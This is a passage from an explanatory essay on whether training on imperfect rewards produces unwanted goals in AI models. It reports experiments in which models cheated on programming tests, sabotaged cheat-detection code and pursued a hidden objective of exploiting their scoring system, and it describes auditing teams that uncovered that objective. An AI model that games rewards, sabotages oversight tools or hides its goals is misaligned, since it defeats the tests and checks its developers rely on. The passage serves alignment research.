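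Betley and colleagues trained their model on examples, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when a reward is imperfect. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with programming tasks that a model could cheat on, for instance by ending the test program early in a way that looked like success. They first gave the model documents describing such tricks. As it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases.

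A small change to the prompt produced their most informative result. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The tasks and scoring were the same, so the reward alone can't explain the difference in what the model learned. The difference apparently depended on whether cheating broke the rules the model had been given.

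This is hard to fit into the comparison with evolution, which compares only the objective and the resulting goals. It supports the general conclusion that training on an imperfect reward can produce unwanted goals or dispositions. But it also limits how far the analogy applies, because it shows that developers can change how a model generalises without improving the reward. A forecast based only on the gap between the reward and the developers' intention will miss this.

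None of these experiments measures how often ordinary training produces such failures. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin in the same place, and MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on. These choices are reasonable for studying a failure, but they also make it more common. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to choose a varied set of training runs in advance, test each model in situations that separate the intended goal from plausible alternatives, and report every result.

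They would also need a reliable way to recognise a learned goal, and one experiment has tested this. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. The model also exploited some errors that it had read about but that training had never rewarded. Four teams then tried to discover the objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders, while the team that could only question the model failed. A goal that developed by itself might be harder to find, because nobody would know whether one existed or when to stop looking.
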